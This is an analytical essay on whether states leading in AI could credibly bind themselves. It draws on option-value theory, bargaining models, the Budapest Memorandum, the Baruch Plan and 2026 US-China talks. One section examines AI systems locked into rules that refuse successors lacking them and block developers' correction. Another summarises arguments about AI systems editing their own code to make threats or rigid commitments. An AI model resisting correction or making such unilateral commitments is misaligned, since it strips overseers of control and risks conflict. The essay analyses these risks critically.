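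3. A mistaken limit that nobody can lift may cost more than the trust it bought.

Specialists disagree about whether AI could give any state a decisive advantage, and estimates of how long a state would need to rebuild its AI capability range from months to a decade. But this uncertainty is also a reason for a state to bind itself. A government that does not know who will hold office in 20 years may want to restrain its successors, and rivals who are equally unsure may attack if it does not.

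Numerical limits become outdated especially quickly. If algorithms kept improving at the rate estimated earlier, then after three years a training run under MIRI's draft ceiling could produce a model that would take 27 times as much computation to train today. The limit would be too loose for anyone worried about superintelligence, but might still be too tight for a state that wanted a large model for medical research. A broad rule, such as never destroying another state's ability to retaliate, should last longer but is much harder to check.

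A permanent limit can keep disadvantaging a state long after it has stopped building trust, because rivals that catch up or gain some other protection no longer need the reassurance. The best objection is that the damage from a nuclear war is permanent too, so a state should be willing to accept a limit it may come to regret a good deal if that makes such a war less likely.

### The value of being able to change one's mind

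Economists can estimate the value of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to preserve or develop land when development is irreversible and future benefits are uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the model with two periods and assumed that the uncertainty disappears at the start of the second.

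Suppose that damming a valley would bring 1 unit of benefit now and 5 later. Left alone, the valley brings nothing now and will be worth either 8 or 0 later, with equal chances. An owner who uses the average value of 4 will build at once, because the dam brings 6 in total. But an owner who waits will learn the valley's true value before choosing, and can keep the valley if it is worth 8 or build the dam and get 5 if it is worth 0. Waiting brings 6.5 on average, so it is better than building at once.

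Option value is what the owner gains by being able to use the new information:

option value = E[max(K, L)] − max(E[K], E[L])

K is the later value of preserving the valley, L is the later value of developing it, and E means the average over possible futures. Here the option value is 6.5 − 5 = 1.5. It is never negative, and it does not depend on the owner disliking risk. Fisher stresses that waiting has option value only if the owner learns something new and can still act on it.

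A permanent limit on AI resembles the dam, since the state gives up the chance to act on what it learns later. But refusing the limit may also have irreversible results, such as a war that the limit would have prevented. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes this point about environmental policy, where both the lost benefits and the money spent on a policy may be impossible to recover.

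The valley does not react when its owner decides to wait, but a rival might attack a state that does. In the worked example from the theory of commitment problems, the rising state gets 2.2 if it binds itself. If it keeps its freedom, its rival goes to war and it gets only 1.8. Option value leaves out rivals' reactions, so it overstates the case for staying free.

### What a permanent limit would have to achieve

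The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. Without a limit, a leading state faces a 5 per cent chance of a war that would cost it 40. A permanent limit would cut that chance to 2 per cent, which is worth 0.03 × 40 = 1.2. But with probability p, a state outside the agreement will overtake the leader because of the limit, at a cost of 10. The permanent limit is worthwhile only if

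10p < 1.2

which means that p must be below 12 per cent. The table changes one guess at a time.

| Guess that changes | Gain from the limit | The limit pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 12% |
| War would cost 80 | 2.4 | 24% |
| Without a limit, the chance of war is 10% | 3.2 | 32% |
| The limit cuts the chance of war only to 4% | 0.4 | 4% |
| Being overtaken would cost 40 | 1.2 | 3% |

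Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and plausible guesses put the threshold anywhere from 3 to 32 per cent. The example still helps show where the disagreement lies. Someone who thinks war over AI is very unlikely should rarely want a permanent limit, even one that would work perfectly. Even someone who fears war should ask how much the limit would reduce the risk, because a rival that does not believe in the limit gives the leader nothing in return.

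### A state outside the agreement

If the United States and China froze their AI systems, a third country two years behind could catch up in two years and be a year ahead after three, at the usual rate of progress. It would probably take longer, because the two leaders have about 88 per cent of the world's AI computing power, on the rough figures used earlier, and many countries share the rest. The leaders could also ask the few countries that make advanced chips to stop supplying anyone who refused to join the freeze.

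The danger is greater if the leader limits only itself. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that China proposes AI "arms control" to restrain the United States while Chinese companies catch up. It expects Beijing to then use heavy subsidies to drive American companies out of business. This is a critic's reading of Chinese motives, but a one-sided limit can help a rival whatever its motives.

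A leader does not necessarily lose when a rival catches up, since a rival with equal power has less to fear and less reason to attack. But if the rival then pulls ahead, the former leader needs the same reassurance it once gave. A one-sided permanent limit would leave the former leader unable to compete and dependent on the other state's promises.

Promises about use carry less of this danger than limits on capability. A state that gives up only the option of attacking first can keep improving its AI, so its restraint gives an outsider little advantage.

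### A rule that nobody can correct

The greatest risk of a permanent mistake comes from limits built into AI systems. Each system might refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same rule. If each generation passed the rule on with 99.9 per cent reliability, the rule would have about a 99 per cent chance of surviving ten generations, whether it was written well or badly.

Suppose an AI system is permanently locked into a rule that it must always respect the sovereignty of other states. Governments disagree about which territories are sovereign, and Taiwan is the most dangerous example. A system with a mistaken view might refuse to help defend an ally, or might help a government crush a region that the system wrongly classed as a rebel province. Developers would normally retrain the system, but the lock is designed to prevent that.

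Patell and Guest warn that someone could also write the rule in bad faith. An official with access to the training process might add a clause that favours one leader or party, and each generation of AI would then protect it.

Whoever can correct a system's goals can also remove the restraint, and no technical method completely avoids this conflict. But a state can decide whose approval a change requires. If developers needed the agreement of both the leading state and its rival to change the rule, they could still correct an error that both recognised, and neither government could act alone. However, developers would be unable to correct a mistake that benefited one of the two governments.

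Keeping the rule outside the AI system would be safer than making the AI's goals permanent. Chips could require a licence from both countries and stop working when it ran out. The two governments would then decide whether the limit lapsed or continued, and they can change their minds more easily than a system designed never to change.

### Racing to commit first

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a danger that arises when agents gain by binding themselves before others do. The argument concerns AI systems that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a believable threat if resisting would be worse, and makes threats if it expects others to give in.

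The simplest case is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other must swerve or crash. If both do this at the same moment, they crash. Everyone would do better by learning more before committing, but each agent gains by committing sooner, when it knows less.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks a fair division follows the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side a gain in proportion to its largest possible gain.

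Suppose two systems have 10 units to divide and the second can use at most 5. The Nash solution gives each system 5 units, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 6.7 and the second about 3.3. If each is committed to the solution that favours it, their demands add up to 11.7. Each then sees the other as a bully, and they could go to war because they disagree about what is fair.

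Kokotajlo introduced the post as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", but later added that it had stood the test of time. One objection is that people rarely fight to the end over such things. He replies that an AI could make a drastic commitment just by editing its own code, and that others might be unable to retaliate against it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* claimed a solution in April 2025. Within days its author reported a possibly fatal flaw, but still hoped the method could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating.

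Leskelä gives a reason to expect the race to start later than Kokotajlo fears. Today's AI systems come from training and may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. A commitment gains nothing if others cannot check it, so early systems may be poor at binding themselves even if they are superhuman at other tasks. They might later redesign themselves to be more transparent, which would make both peace agreements and threats easier to believe.

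Promises of restraint are much safer than demands in this respect, just as two drivers who both commit to swerving do not crash. They become dangerous when a state attaches a threat, such as a pledge never to attack first but to destroy any data centre that crosses a certain line. Two such pledges, made hastily and with different lines, could lead to conflict, as happens with the bargaining systems.

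Leading states face a milder version of the same pressure even without threats. A promise of restraint is most believable before a state gains its advantage, which is also when it knows least about what AI will do. Committing early therefore makes the promise more credible but leaves the state less able to adjust as it learns more.

### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, it left more than 4,500 nuclear weapons in Ukraine, the third-largest arsenal in the world. Russia had removed the short-range weapons by May 1992. About 1,900 long-range warheads remained, along with 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers.

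In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union to Russia for dismantling. Russia would pay for the uranium in them with fuel for Ukrainian power stations, and the United States would fund the destruction of missiles, silos and bombers. That December, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States pledged to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to threaten or use force against it. The last warheads left in June 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022.

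Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons, a step it could hardly reverse, in return for promises that Russia could quickly break. The memorandum set no penalty for breaking them. Ukraine had sought stronger guarantees, but the American government refused. Mariana Budjeryn, a historian of Ukraine's disarmament, explains in Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022) that the pledges mostly repeated existing ones, such as those in the UN Charter. The only new element was a duty to consult if problems arose. When the other signatories met in Paris in March 2014, Russia's foreign minister was in the city but did not attend.

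Whether Ukraine gave up usable weapons is still in dispute. Budjeryn holds that launch authority stayed in Moscow and that President Leonid Kravchuk's only veto depended on the loyalty of a missile commander. Kravchuk asked for a button that could block a launch, but specialists found it infeasible. Steven Pifer, who negotiated for the United States, gives a different account in *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025). Ukrainian officials told the Americans that no missile could leave Ukraine without Kravchuk's order. Retired Russian officers later confirmed to Pifer that Ukrainian personnel alone had guarded the stored warheads.

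Having a veto is still very different from being able to launch. While the weapons were in Ukraine, Time reported that senior Russian officers expected the Ukrainians to need six months to a year to break the codes. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites Western analysts who estimated 12 to 18 months. Budjeryn agrees that Ukraine could technically have taken control with some effort, but King's College London's *Would Russia have invaded Ukraine if Soviet nuclear weapons had remained* reports that many people consider this unlikely.

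Because the missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, Budjeryn doubts that they could have threatened the Russian targets that mattered, even under Ukrainian control. The bombs and cruise missiles carried by the aircraft would have suited Ukraine better, and Russian officers thought Ukraine most wanted to unlock those. Ukraine also lacked the facilities to produce new warheads, although its factories had built most of the Soviet Union's land-based strategic missiles.

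Not all American officials thought the obstacles were insurmountable. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* quotes a memo in which James Woolsey, soon to be head of the CIA, concluded that Ukraine's military industry could support a nuclear-armed state. Georgia's leader, Eduard Shevardnadze, a former Soviet foreign minister, told Kravchuk in April 1993 that even one nuclear missile would protect Ukraine's independence.

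Ukraine seems to have given up the option of building a deterrent within a year or two, rather than a working one. That option looks much more valuable now than it did in 1994. Pifer reports that few people in Kyiv expected a major Russian attack, and thinks Ukraine might have chosen differently if they had. But if Ukraine had kept the weapons, it would probably have lost its Western aid during an economic collapse, and Russia could have cut off its oil and gas. Budjeryn still thinks disarming was the right decision and blames the West for doing too little afterwards to honour the memorandum.

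An AI leader would face a much smaller risk to its survival than Ukraine did, because Ukraine was the weaker side, whereas the leader would be giving up part of a lead and could keep its nuclear arsenal. But the leader should still not give up something physical, as Ukraine did, unless it receives something physical in return or can reverse the step, because a rival may not keep its promise if the balance of power changes.

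### Notice, stages and expiry dates

Most arms treaties deal with uncertainty through a withdrawal clause, like the one the United States used to leave the ABM Treaty after giving notice. A notice period protects others only if the departing state cannot prepare in the meantime, or if preparing takes a long time. Japan's notice of withdrawal from the naval treaties worked as a warning because battleships took years to build.

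North Korea shows how little a notice period may achieve by itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that it had only one day left to wait.

A second safeguard is to disarm in stages, each in return for something from the other side. If a leader scraps its chips in ten equal instalments and its rival stops cooperating after the third, the leader still has 70 per cent of them. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts about a week later. They acted quickly because they used no treaty or inspectors, but this left each side unsure how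 fully the other had complied.

Staged exchanges work less well when one side is far ahead, because the weaker side has less to offer in return. They also take time, and a leader close to a decisive advantage might reach it before the last instalment. Ukraine's bargain was partly staged, since Ukraine received fuel as it sent warheads away. But the promise not to invade could not be divided into stages, because Russia had to keep it every year after the last warhead had gone.

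An expiry date gives a state option value by making governments reconsider a limit after they have learned more. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. That had looked like "a long shot" in 1992 and 1993, according to the American negotiator Thomas Graham, cited in The National Interest. A temporary limit can therefore become permanent once states have seen it work.

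A limit with an expiry date can also lapse. Shortly before New START expired, participants on the podcast The Trialogue recalled that Russia had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. The American government had not officially replied. An expiry date also gives a rival reason to worry in advance, as Israel did about the Iran deal, and perhaps to attack before the limit ends. Limits that continue unless a state objects are therefore more reassuring than limits that end unless everyone renews them.

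### Whether a slow exit is credible enough

A state can combine these safeguards into a limit that it may lift only slowly and in full view. It would announce its intention, keep inspectors in place throughout a notice period, and then lift the limit in stages. Rivals could respond as soon as they heard the announcement.

In the earlier example, rivals needed 6 months to notice secret work and 9 to respond. If the state announces its exit openly, rivals don't need to detect it, so an exit that takes more than 9 months protects them. In Gan's model, the longer a pause lasts, the less time a state needs to make 12 months' worth of progress. If work could begin only after the notice period, the state would need to give no notice at the start of the pause, about 2 months' notice after one year and about 5 months' after two. The agreement should therefore lengthen the notice period as computing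 power grows.

Allowing the state to leave lawfully would not slow it down if it left secretly. Inspectors would still need to catch cheating early, at the same cost as before. But the state would have less reason to cheat, because it could leave openly if circumstances changed.

A rival can accept an agreement with a slow exit even if it expects a later government to leave. Let e be the chance that a later government leaves in order to dominate, and r the chance that the rival can stop it in time. The rival's risk is e(1 − r). In the earlier example, the rival would wait as long as this risk was at most one in five. If e is 50 per cent, r has to be at least 60 per cent. If the rival is certain that a later government will leave, r has to be at least 80 per cent.

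The announcement could itself provoke a war, because the rival would learn that its position is about to get worse. Staging the exit reduces this danger. In the earlier illustration of Powell's condition, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning could cause a preventive war. Suppose lifting the limit would shift that chance by 40 points. Lifting it all at once would exceed the threshold, but lifting it in four steps of 10 points would keep each shift below the threshold, provided the two states renegotiated their bargain between steps.

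A long notice period for ending the limit may be too slow if an outsider suddenly pulls ahead. The leader and its rival could agree in advance to lift the limit faster if both consented. Both would often want to, since an outsider that threatened one would probably threaten the other. But if the outsider was the rival's ally, the rival might refuse, and the leader would have to wait out the full notice period.

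Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that a limit with a slow exit cuts the chance of war only to 3 per cent, a gain of 0.8, but reduces the loss from being overtaken from 10 to 3. The slow-exit limit is then worth 0.8 − 3p, compared with 1.2 − 10p for a permanent limit. The permanent limit is better if p is below about 6 per cent, the slow-exit limit is better if p is between about 6 and 27 per cent, and the state should accept neither if p is higher.

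If rivals trusted the slow exit less, and it cut the chance of war only to 4 per cent, it would be the best choice only when p was between about 11 and 13 per cent. Most of the value of a slow exit therefore depends on whether rivals believe they could respond in time.

Rivals are more likely to believe a revocable commitment while the leader's advantage is modest. A rival with a seventh of the leader's chips gains little from nine months' warning if all it can do is restart its own programme, because the leader will speed up too. It would need another safeguard, such as the ability to sabotage exposed data centres or a deposit of chips that it would receive when the leader gave notice. Without one, the rival would learn only how long it had left to attack.

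A permanent limit would help such a rival more, but few limits on AI can be permanent. The main steps that a later government could not undo are publishing models, sharing methods and locking rules into AI systems, and the objection from uncertainty is strongest against locked-in rules. A state that gives up chips or data centres can rebuild them, so it can choose only how long rebuilding would take and how clearly others would see it.

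## Whether a leading state would agree, and when

In the worked example, the rising state gains from binding itself only while its rival can still fight on equal terms. Once the balance has shifted, the rival will accept almost any offer, so the rising state would have peace without a limit, and a limit would only leave it with less.

A state therefore has the best reason to accept limits some time before it dominates. Whether it can do so depends partly on whether states can trade the sources of their power as they trade land or money.

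### Trading away power before it arrives

Governments negotiate over the fleets, borders and factories that will decide who is strong later, but most models of preventive war treat the coming shift in power as fixed. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) modelled two states that divide a territory over many rounds. A state's share after one round determines its chance of winning a war in the next, so a state that gives up land will find the next demand harder to refuse.

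The state that gains cannot promise to stop, so one might expect the other to fight at the first demand. Fearon found that it won't, provided that small transfers of land change the odds of war only slightly. The state making the demands takes a slice just small enough that its rival would rather lose it than fight, and then takes another. In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and the slice in each round is

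c(1 − δ)²

where c is what a war would cost the state that gives way, and δ is again the weight on the next round. Suppose war costs as much as the whole territory yields in one round, so that c is 1, and δ is 0.9. Each slice is then 1 per cent of the territory, and a state that began with half of it would disappear after 50 rounds without a war. If land brought income but no military strength, the same state would concede 10 per cent in the first round and nothing afterwards.

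The two states settle into a rough balance when extra land adds little to a state's military strength, but the larger state gradually absorbs the smaller when it adds a lot. AI may be closer to the second case, because a state with more chips can run more AI systems to help design the next ones.

War becomes possible again when a small concession makes one side's odds of victory jump. Fearon imagines two capitals with a river halfway between them, where a state that gains land on the other's side of the river is certain to win a war. If one state is already strong enough that it would rather fight than accept the current border, the other may go to war rather than give up any land on its own side, because it could not trust a promise to take no more. A decisive advantage in AI would make the odds jump in the same way.

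Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why a rising state does not hand over some of its future strength. In his model, each offer divides both territory and the military resources that would decide a later war. The rising state can always find an offer that its rival prefers to fighting, however large or fast the shift in power would have been. Chadefaux concluded that such a shift cannot explain a war between two states by itself; something must also have stopped them from trading power, or made the trade not worthwhile.

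He gives many examples of such trades. In the 18th century the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. In 1951 France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a joint High Authority, which could fine members that broke the rules. It could not force them to obey, but its monitoring would have given early warning of rearmament while the German economy kept growing. This arrangement is an attractive model for AI chips, which, like coal and steel, have both civilian and military uses. But West Germany was then a defeated and occupied country, so the case is poor evidence that a leading state would agree to such limits voluntarily.

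Chadefaux also thinks that many trades of power leave no record, because states quietly avoid growing in ways that would alarm their neighbours. He identifies several obstacles to such trades, all of which could arise with AI.

| Obstacle | Chadefaux's reasoning | How it could affect AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power comes in jumps | A state cannot give up half of its first nuclear weapon. It must concede too little to satisfy its rival, or so much that it now needs reassurance itself | If one new system brought a decisive advantage, no partial limit might suit both sides |
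| The same asset brings wealth and power | A rising state that cares less about the future than its rival does may refuse to give up enough wealth today | A limit on chips would also slow medicine and business |
| Other rivals | Strength that a state gives up to satisfy one rival also weakens it against the rest | An American limit meant for China would change the balance with Russia too |
| Domestic politics | People may value the strength for its own sake, and a new leader may undo the bargain | A president may treat leadership in AI as a source of national pride |

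The second obstacle may be a particular problem for the United States. Chadefaux suspects that democratic leaders are less patient than autocrats, which would make a rising democracy and a declining autocracy the most dangerous pair. He warns that this difference in patience is hard to test, because nobody can directly observe how much a government values the future.

### Whether the United States bound itself after 1945

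The political scientist John Ikenberry gives a different reason for a dominant state to accept limits. In *After Victory* (2001), he argues that the winner of a great war can dominate other states, withdraw, or build institutions that also constrain itself. He says the United States chose the third option after 1945. It gave weaker countries a regular say through the United Nations, NATO and the new economic institutions, and in return they accepted American leadership. This reduced the need for coercion. It also let Americans use their strength to write rules that might still serve them when they were weaker.

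Realists, who think power matters far more than institutions, reply that the United States kept its freedom of action wherever it cared about the outcome, as Randall Schweller argued in a 2001 review of Ikenberry's book. Some evidence supports this view. The United States has a veto in the UN Security Council and enough votes to block major decisions at the International Monetary Fund. The North Atlantic Treaty requires each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary" when an ally is attacked. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold without consulting those governments, and in 1986 the United States rejected a World Court judgment against its actions in Nicaragua.

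These institutions left American military power intact, so at most they changed incentives. They worked well with allies, who feared the Soviet Union more than they feared Washington, and Washington needed those allies to counter the Soviets. A state with a decisive advantage would not need allies in that way. It also would not expect to grow weaker, and that expectation is half of Ikenberry's reason for binding oneself early. His case also provides little evidence about reassuring an enemy, which the United States tried to do with the Baruch Plan.

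### A monopolist offers to give up the bomb

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, and it offered to give them up. Its officials did not expect the monopoly to last. In September 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They thought only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could bring lasting security.

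The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. To prepare its position, the US government appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a board of technical advisers under David Lilienthal. The advisers doubted that inspectors could police national atomic industries, since the same plants could supply both power stations and bombs. They proposed an international authority that would run the dangerous activities itself. Other countries would then know that any country running such a plant on its own had broken the rules, without having to guess its intentions.

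The advisers relied on openness and cooperation more than on punishment, as Los Alamos National Laboratory notes. President Harry Truman then chose Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, and he wanted penalties. His speech of 14 June 1946, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), promised that the United States would do three things once the controls and penalties were working:

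- stop making atomic bombs;
- dispose of the bombs it had;
- give the authority everything it knew about producing atomic energy.

The plan combined both kinds of commitment. Scrapping the bombs and handing over the plants would have removed a capability, and the penalties would have changed incentives for any country that tried to get it back. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants could make a bomb within 12 months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. Several countries would have had this option, because the authority would have spread its plants around the world. But Americans would still have been the only people who had built a bomb, so the United States could probably have rebuilt the fastest.

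### The veto and the order of disarmament

Baruch thought a year's warning left no time for long debates about punishment. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block such punishment. He therefore proposed that no country have a veto over penalties for atomic violations.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, refused to weaken the veto. The change would formally have bound the United States too, but a majority would have been far more likely to punish Moscow than Washington. When the Atomic Energy Commission voted on the American proposals that December, ten members supported them, and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Removing the veto would therefore have raised p in the condition pL > G mainly for the Soviet Union.

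The two governments also disagreed about who should give something up first. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a history written for the US Congress, traces the American position to arguments inside Acheson's committee. Bush argued that giving up the atomic monopoly in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger, because it still had a huge army while the United States had sent most of its soldiers home after the war. Acheson wanted each stage to show whether other countries were cooperating before the next one began. Lilienthal's advisers disliked including the stages in their report, since doing so implied that they distrusted the Russians, but they gave in because someone else would otherwise have written the section.

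The committee's plan did not say when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's covering letter explained that it would have to stop at some later stage, but not necessarily when governments accepted the plan or when the authority began work. Baruch's speech did not give a date either. The United States would also share information in steps. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) suggested at least four, starting with whatever other delegations needed to judge the proposals. All the working plants would be on American soil throughout the transition, so the United States would have the advantage if the arrangement broke down.

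To Moscow, this meant admitting foreign managers and surveyors at once in return for American disarmament at an unknown date. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its bomb programme while the United States continued making bombs. On 1 July, less than three weeks after the speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb on a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

Gromyko had presented his government's own proposal on 19 June. It reversed the order:

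1. Governments would sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons.
2. Within three months, they would destroy all existing bombs.
3. Each country would pass laws to punish its own violators.
4. Committees would work out how to exchange scientific information and check compliance.

The Soviet plan would have required the United States, the only country with bombs, to destroy them within three months, with no agreement yet on how to check anyone else. It left future production to promises and national laws. Wu quotes the historian Joseph Nogee, who thought it hardly amounted to a plan.

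### How the talks collapsed

In July 1946 Gromyko said his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The commission turned to a technical committee, which reported in October that it had found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible. But almost all the committee's information had come from the United States, and the Soviet member called it "limited and incomplete". Negotiators on AI would have a similar problem if only the leading state knew what the most advanced systems could do.

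Baruch resigned after the December vote. The Security Council could not agree on the commission's report and sent the question back in March 1947. The Soviet Union proposed 12 amendments that would have changed basic features of the plan, and the majority rejected them. By May 1948 the commission was reporting a deadlock. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6 but could not impose it. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and the talks stopped in November.

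Historians can blame the Baruch Plan's failure on the American terms or on Soviet determination to have the bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and probably would not have abandoned it for a better timetable. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement was possible or desirable. Support elsewhere was also weaker than it looked. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1944 to 1951, concludes that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens survival, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical".

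Still, the American terms made refusal easy. The United States would have given up little by halting bomb production on the first day, since it could have kept its existing bombs as insurance, and the halt would have tested whether the Soviet proposal was sincere.

The Baruch Plan is only a partial guide to what an AI leader would do. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and could not easily have imposed its will on the Soviet Union, so it did not have a decisive advantage when it made the offer. It also offered to give up the bomb partly because it expected to lose its monopoly anyway.

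### Why the best time to agree seems too early

An invented example shows how a leader's growing confidence affects a negotiation. Two states are racing to build advanced AI. The winner gets 9 units of value and the loser gets 1, but each state also loses 1 unit to the expense and danger of racing. If they accept limits instead, they can divide all 10 units without that loss. A state with a chance p of winning can expect 9p + (1 − p) − 1, or 8p, from the race.

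| Leader's chance of winning | What the leader expects from the race | What its rival expects | Would the leader accept 5 each? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 60% | 4.8 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 70% | 5.6 | 2.4 | No |
| 90% | 7.2 | 0.8 | No |

The leader would rather race than accept equal limits once its chance of winning passes 62.5 per cent. Unequal limits could still suit both sides, because the race wastes 2 units whoever wins. If the leader's chance is 90 per cent, a division of 8 and 2 would leave both better off than racing. Japan accepted an unequal ratio in the naval treaty of 1922. But a rival with a fifth of the total may be too weak to defend even that share, so even if the two agreed on terms, the rival would have little reason to believe they would last.

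The prospect of a lasting agreement can cause delay. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon separates the problem of agreeing on terms from the problem of enforcing them. States that care more about the future are easier to hold to a deal because they fear losing its later benefits. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, since the terms will affect them for longer. Governments may therefore find a permanent limit on AI harder to negotiate than a temporary one, and the race would continue while they negotiated.

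Leaders also feel the least pressure to act early in a race. According to an analysis in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, for proposals as radical as Baruch's to be politically possible, the technology had to be spectacularly disruptive and people had to feel that international politics was in crisis. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made the danger vivid, but it also showed the world that the United States had already won the race, so alarm was greatest when the two sides were least equal.

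An incident involving AI could provide a warning before anyone has won. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran, Washington and Beijing came close to war over false intelligence that an AI system had produced. An incident like that frightens both governments without giving either an advantage. But it is more likely to persuade them to avoid accidents than to limit how powerful their AI becomes.

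Uncertainty about who will win makes a limit look like insurance, but uncertainty about what AI will be able to do can work against an agreement, because leaders are afraid of giving up something extremely valuable. War on the Rocks argues that great powers will be reluctant to accept any limits on AI because they are so unsure of its military value and because it changes so fast.

A second chance for agreement can come after the weaker side catches up. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a June 2026 essay on the lessons for AI, argues that the first Soviet atomic test ended the chance to create a central atomic authority. Governments later accepted narrower measures, beginning with the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, and the two superpowers limited their missiles in 1972, when both had large arsenals. If an AI leader gained a lasting advantage, that second chance would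 never come.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States leads China in computing power and, by a smaller margin, in model quality, but neither government acts as if the race were over. By the reasoning above, this should be a fairly good time to negotiate. So far, the two governments have agreed only to talk and to keep people involved in military decisions.

After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the two countries announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. According to the Chinese account of the summit,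 AI must remain under human control and the two countries can jointly prevent its misuse.

War on the Rocks compares these steps with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which the Americans used to prevent misunderstandings during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. The new steps have no inspections or penalties and do not slow either country's AI development. They could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but they would not help if its rival deliberately broke a promise, since the rival could stop answering.

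In November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen, China. On 20 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that the two leaders had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation that uses AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

The November understanding at most changes incentives, because a leader who ignored every penalty could break it at once. Nobody has named a penalty, and foreigners would find it very hard to tell whether a person had really made a decision or had only approved a machine's advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such advice unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. Even perfect compliance would not protect a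 weaker state from domination, because a human could order an attack with weapons that AI had designed.

Bessent said that the understanding would not affect competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said China's chip industry was probably many years behind. Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

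Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he has also said people have to watch it carefully. China's current five-year plan calls on the country to take the lead in science and technology. Some American politicians want limits, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The administration has adopted neither.

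### Two arguments for a less anxious leader

In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" to mean a type of foreign policy rather than a limit on AI. Under this policy, the United States takes on fewer military commitments abroad and concentrates on its economy. They want looser regulation of American AI companies, more investment in computing power, and better access to foreign supplies. They expect AI to let the armed forces shrink without losing combat power.

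A rival might welcome a smaller American military presence near its borders, but it would still face a growing American lead in AI. The argument is more useful on China. Lonergan and Jensen do not think Chinese progress in AI threatens America's survival, because the United States has a secure location and nuclear weapons. In their view, a gap between the two countries matters only if it becomes large enough to endanger American security. A government that believed this could accept near-equality with much less political difficulty than one that believed the winner of the race would rule the world.

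| Step or proposal | What it limits | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| September dialogue and incident channel | Nothing; the governments exchange information | Neither |
| November understanding on military decisions | Major operations that AI launches without a person | Incentive-changing, with no stated penalty |
| American chip restrictions | China's computing power | Neither, since they restrict the rival |
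| CSIS's strategy of restraint | American military commitments abroad | Neither, as far as AI is concerned |

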